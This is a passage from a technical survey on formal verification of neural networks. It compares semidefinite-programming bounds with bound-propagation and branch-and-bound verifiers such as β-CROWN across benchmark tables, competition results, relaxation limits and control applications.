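The best multiplier always lies at zero or at a bend, so the verifier can find it by sorting the bends, without a linear-programming solver. With several half-spaces, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

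### Seven networks with published SDP results

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on seven convolutional networks that Dathathri and colleagues had certified with their first-order semidefinite solver. Wang and colleagues quoted the published semidefinite results because repeating those runs for 200 images would have taken about 5,400 GPU hours. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran the same networks with BICCOS and clipping. The table shows verified accuracy in percent, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. "Wider" means training on attacks of radius 4.4/255.

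| Network | Attack upper bound | CROWN | SDP (2020) | β-CROWN (2021) | BICCOS with clipping (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 activations | 76.5 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 50.0 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000, wider | 49.5 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000, mixed training | 53.0 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000, mixed and wider | 57.5 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
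| CIFAR-10, 20,000 | 65.0 | 21.5 | 32.8 | 46.5 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 20,000, wider | 63.5 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 54.0 | 60.5 |

β-CROWN verified more images than the semidefinite program on all seven networks. It took between 6 and 50 seconds per image on average, while the semidefinite program took more than 20 hours. On one CIFAR-10 network, even plain CROWN came out slightly ahead of the semidefinite program.

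The small differences between the SDP and β-CROWN columns mean little, because the semidefinite figures come from the first 100 or 500 test images and the β-CROWN figures from the first 200. On the MNIST network, the attack upper bound was 80.0% for the semidefinite sample and 76.5% for the β-CROWN sample. A lead of two points on the networks with mixed training could therefore come from the choice of images. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing certified margins on the same images for two of the networks. β-CROWN's bound was tighter on all 100 images and took 3 minutes to compute, compared with an average of 178 minutes for the semidefinite bound.

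The comparison covers only one semidefinite program, which lacks the triangle and product cuts that later work added, and one solver, which stops before reaching the optimum. It also leaves out the MNIST network with ε = 0.1, on which the semidefinite program did best. At ε = 0.3, the program's result was about 37 points below the attack's.

The 2025 column shows how much polytope methods have improved since. On six of the seven networks, verified accuracy is now within 5 points of accuracy under attack. Most of the gain in verified images comes from the cuts, while clipping mainly saves time. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 10,000 activations, clipping reduced β-CROWN's average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds without verifying any more images. The largest gap, 13.5 points, is on the bigger CIFAR-10 network. A tighter relaxation could still help there, but semidefinite solvers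 do worst on networks of that size.

### Small fully connected networks

On small dense networks, semidefinite programs can be ahead. Dathathri and colleagues verified 79.2% of images at ε = 0.1 for an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, where attacks showed that at most 84.0% could be verified. Their table lists 34.4% for the exact solver that Salman and colleagues ran, but this appears to be the share it failed to verify, because the original results give 65.6% verified. The semidefinite program is still ahead by about 14 points, but the exact solver predates GPU branching.

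The networks with five and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons give a more recent comparison. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on them, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio probably used the same networks to test a semidefinite method with products of linear constraints, since the layouts match. With five hidden layers, the semidefinite method came within one point of the attack upper bound. β-CROWN was 14 points below the attack bound, even though it first spent most of its time budget tightening its pre-activation bounds with an integer-programming solver. With eight hidden layers, the semidefinite method was 16 points below the attack bound and β-CROWN was 20 points below, but the semidefinite test may have used a smaller ε.

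The samples differ again, with 100 images for the semidefinite method and 1,000 for β-CROWN, but a 13-point difference in the gap to the attack is hard to explain by sampling alone. Wang and colleagues' tests also predate BICCOS and clipping, so the semidefinite method probably did lead on these networks in 2021, but it is uncertain whether it still does in 2026.

### What VNN-COMP can show

The annual competition compares complete verifiers on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 and again in 2026. The next five tools in 2025 were NeuralSAT, which combines linear programming with clause learning, a technique from logic solvers; PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes; and NNV and nnenum, which use star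 sets (linear images of polytopes). None of these six teams mentions a semidefinite program or an ellipsoid in its description.

The 2026 edition listed 13 tools. The winner uses bound propagation, branch and bound, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, an integer-programming solver. A new entrant, Vibecheck, came second, and PyRAT came third.

These results don't show that semidefinite relaxations are worse, because nobody entered a method that uses them. The rules make such a method hard to enter. Each benchmark has a total limit of six hours, so a benchmark with 100 instances allows an average of 3.6 minutes for each. Dathathri and colleagues' solver needed up to three hours for a single wrong class. The rules also penalize wrong answers heavily, which is a risk for a solver that tolerates small constraint violations.

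The input regions also favour polytopes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the specification format used before 2026 could not express general linear constraints on the inputs, let alone the quadratic constraint that defines an ℓ2 ball. Version 2.0, released in 2026, supports nonlinear operations. All benchmarks in the regular track were available in the new format, but tools could use the old one if they did not support something in the new one. So that track probably had few curved input regions, if any.

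The participating teams also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it. The competition therefore shows which complete tools work best on problems that the teams want to solve. Isolating the effect of a relaxation would require running the same tool twice with only the relaxation changed.

### What layer-by-layer relaxations cannot express

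Joint polytopes also have a limit, however many neurons they cover. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* illustrates it with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| with four more ReLUs. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). No input gives the midpoint (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1.

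A convex set that contains both outputs of the first layer must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). If the verifier relaxes one layer at a time, constraints on later layers cannot remove a point from an earlier layer's set. The network's output at (1, 1) is 0, so even the best layer-by-layer polytope gives a bound of 0. Multiplying the output weights by T makes the error T, so the error can exceed any threshold. The paper's theorem holds for any polytope of inputs, for relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and for sigmoid and tanh.

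The verifier can overcome this limit by adding a polynomial number of ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged, or by splitting the input region into suitable polytopes. Either change can make a layer-by-layer joint relaxation exact. Rewriting the network is not enough in general for the triangle relaxation, which cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

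The theorem does not formally cover the lifted semidefinite program, which also links the layers through the products of their neuron values, but the plain program fails on the same example. An even mixture of the two inputs above, with the outputs of the four later ReLUs set to zero in both halves, satisfies all its constraints. The average of u₁ − 1 is zero, so z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y hold, and z² = yz holds because both sides are zero. The interval constraint on u₁ holds because the average of u₁² is 2, which equals the limit. The program's bound is therefore 0, the same as the best polytope's, and scaling the output makes its error arbitrarily large.

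The non-negativity constraints of the doubly non-negative relaxation exclude this mixture. For the ReLU that receives u₁ − 1, the difference between output and input is 1 − u₁. The product of this difference and u₁ should never be negative in a real network, but its average over the mixture is −1. If the program also includes the interval limits, no other matrix reaches 0 either, so the bound is strictly positive.

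The completely positive program is both convex and exact, so convexity alone does not rule out exactness. But no convex program solvable in polynomial time can be exact on every network unless P = NP.

### Wide input regions in control

Many neurons are stable over a small box around an image. But in control, a safety proof often has to cover every state the system may occupy, and nearly every neuron can switch between active and inactive over that region. *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) argues that linear bounds are too loose for such regions and that the time needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

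The supporting experiments used random and trained ReLU networks on regions of radius 1 around zero, with three times as many neurons per layer as inputs. In almost all cases, the gap between α-CROWN's bound and the best attack was about ten times the semidefinite program's gap. Another experiment tested whether branching verifiers could prove the semidefinite bound on random networks with ℓ∞ boxes. All of them, including α,β-CROWN, began to struggle at about 10 inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

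Their theorems adapt the random-weights argument of Raghunathan and colleagues to deeper networks and to ℓ2 balls. As the number of inputs d and the layer width grow together, the semidefinite bound on a ball stays constant, while the linear bounds for one hidden layer grow at least like d. This comparison overstates the difference, because the proof for the linear bounds first encloses the ball in a box. α-CROWN can bound each hidden neuron over the ball directly, and the same calculation then gives growth like √d rather than d.

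In the main experiment, Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained networks with two hidden layers to separate two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3 and to satisfy the semidefinite certificate. They then timed how long both verifiers took to prove that a network never misclassifies a point of the inner ball.

| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Semidefinite program | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
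| 7 | 21 | 0.6 s | 14 s |
| 8 | 24 | 3 s | 106 s |
| 9 | 27 | 2.4 s | 508 s |
| 10 | 30 | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 60 | 10 s | timed out |
| 40 | 120 | 163 s | timed out |

From seven inputs on, each extra input multiplies α,β-CROWN's time by 5 to 15. But the test favours the semidefinite program, because training made each network easy for that program to verify. Networks trained against a linear relaxation are similarly easy for linear verifiers. The region is also an ℓ2 ball, on which box-based bounds are weakest, and α,β-CROWN did not yet have the ellipsoid constraint of SDP-CROWN. When Soletskyi and Dalrymple trained for an ℓ∞ box instead, accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute this to the looseness of the semidefinite bound on boxes. The task is also a synthetic classification problem without a control loop.

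Polytope methods have since verified control problems by splitting the state space. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that this works because the linear relaxations tighten as the sub-boxes shrink, so coarse bounds are enough on the smallest ones. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from its target and must decrease along every trajectory. On a competition benchmark of Lyapunov problems, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping, but finished in 22 hours with complete clipping, after 1.1 billion subproblems. A harder version with a larger region took 29 hours.

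That quadrotor has six state variables. Halving every side of a box creates 64 smaller boxes in 6 dimensions and about 10¹² in 40. Clipping removes many of them, but Zhou and colleagues give no evidence that it stops their number from growing exponentially with dimension. The case for semidefinite bounds is therefore strongest for systems with many state variables, but researchers have yet to test the bounds on a real system of that kind.

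### Which method did better where

"Better" in the table means more inputs verified, a tighter bound or, for the concentric spheres, a shorter running time. In each of the last three rows, the study tested only the kind of method named.

| Input region | Activation | Network | Training | Better method | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ box | ReLU | Two hidden layers of 100 | On attacks | Semidefinite program, over an exact solver from 2019 | Dathathri and colleagues; Salman and colleagues |
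| ℓ∞ box | ReLU | Five hidden layers of 100 | Ordinary | Semidefinite program with product cuts, over β-CROWN (different samples) | Lan and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ box | ReLU | Convolutional, 10,000 to 20,000 activations | Wholly or partly on attacks | Branch and bound with cuts | Wang and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| ℓ2 ball | ReLU | Small fully connected | Small spectral norms | Full semidefinite program | Chiu and colleagues |
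| ℓ2 ball | ReLU | Convolutional, up to 65,000 neurons | Small spectral norms | Ellipsoid constraint in bound propagation | Chiu and colleagues |
| ℓ2 ball, radius 1 | ReLU | Two hidden layers of 21 to 120 | Against the semidefinite bound | Semidefinite program | Soletskyi and Dalrymple |
| Ball around each token | Softmax | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | Ordinary | Conic program, over α-CROWN | Ataei |
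| ℓ∞ box | GELU, SiLU | Convolutional, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Not compared | Linear bounds with tuned slopes | Kern and colleagues |
| ℓ∞ box | ReLU | Larger networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | Not compared | Branch and bound with cuts and clipping | Zhou and colleagues |
| Wide box of states | Mixed | Controllers with Lyapunov functions | For stability | Branch and bound with clipping | Zhou and colleagues |
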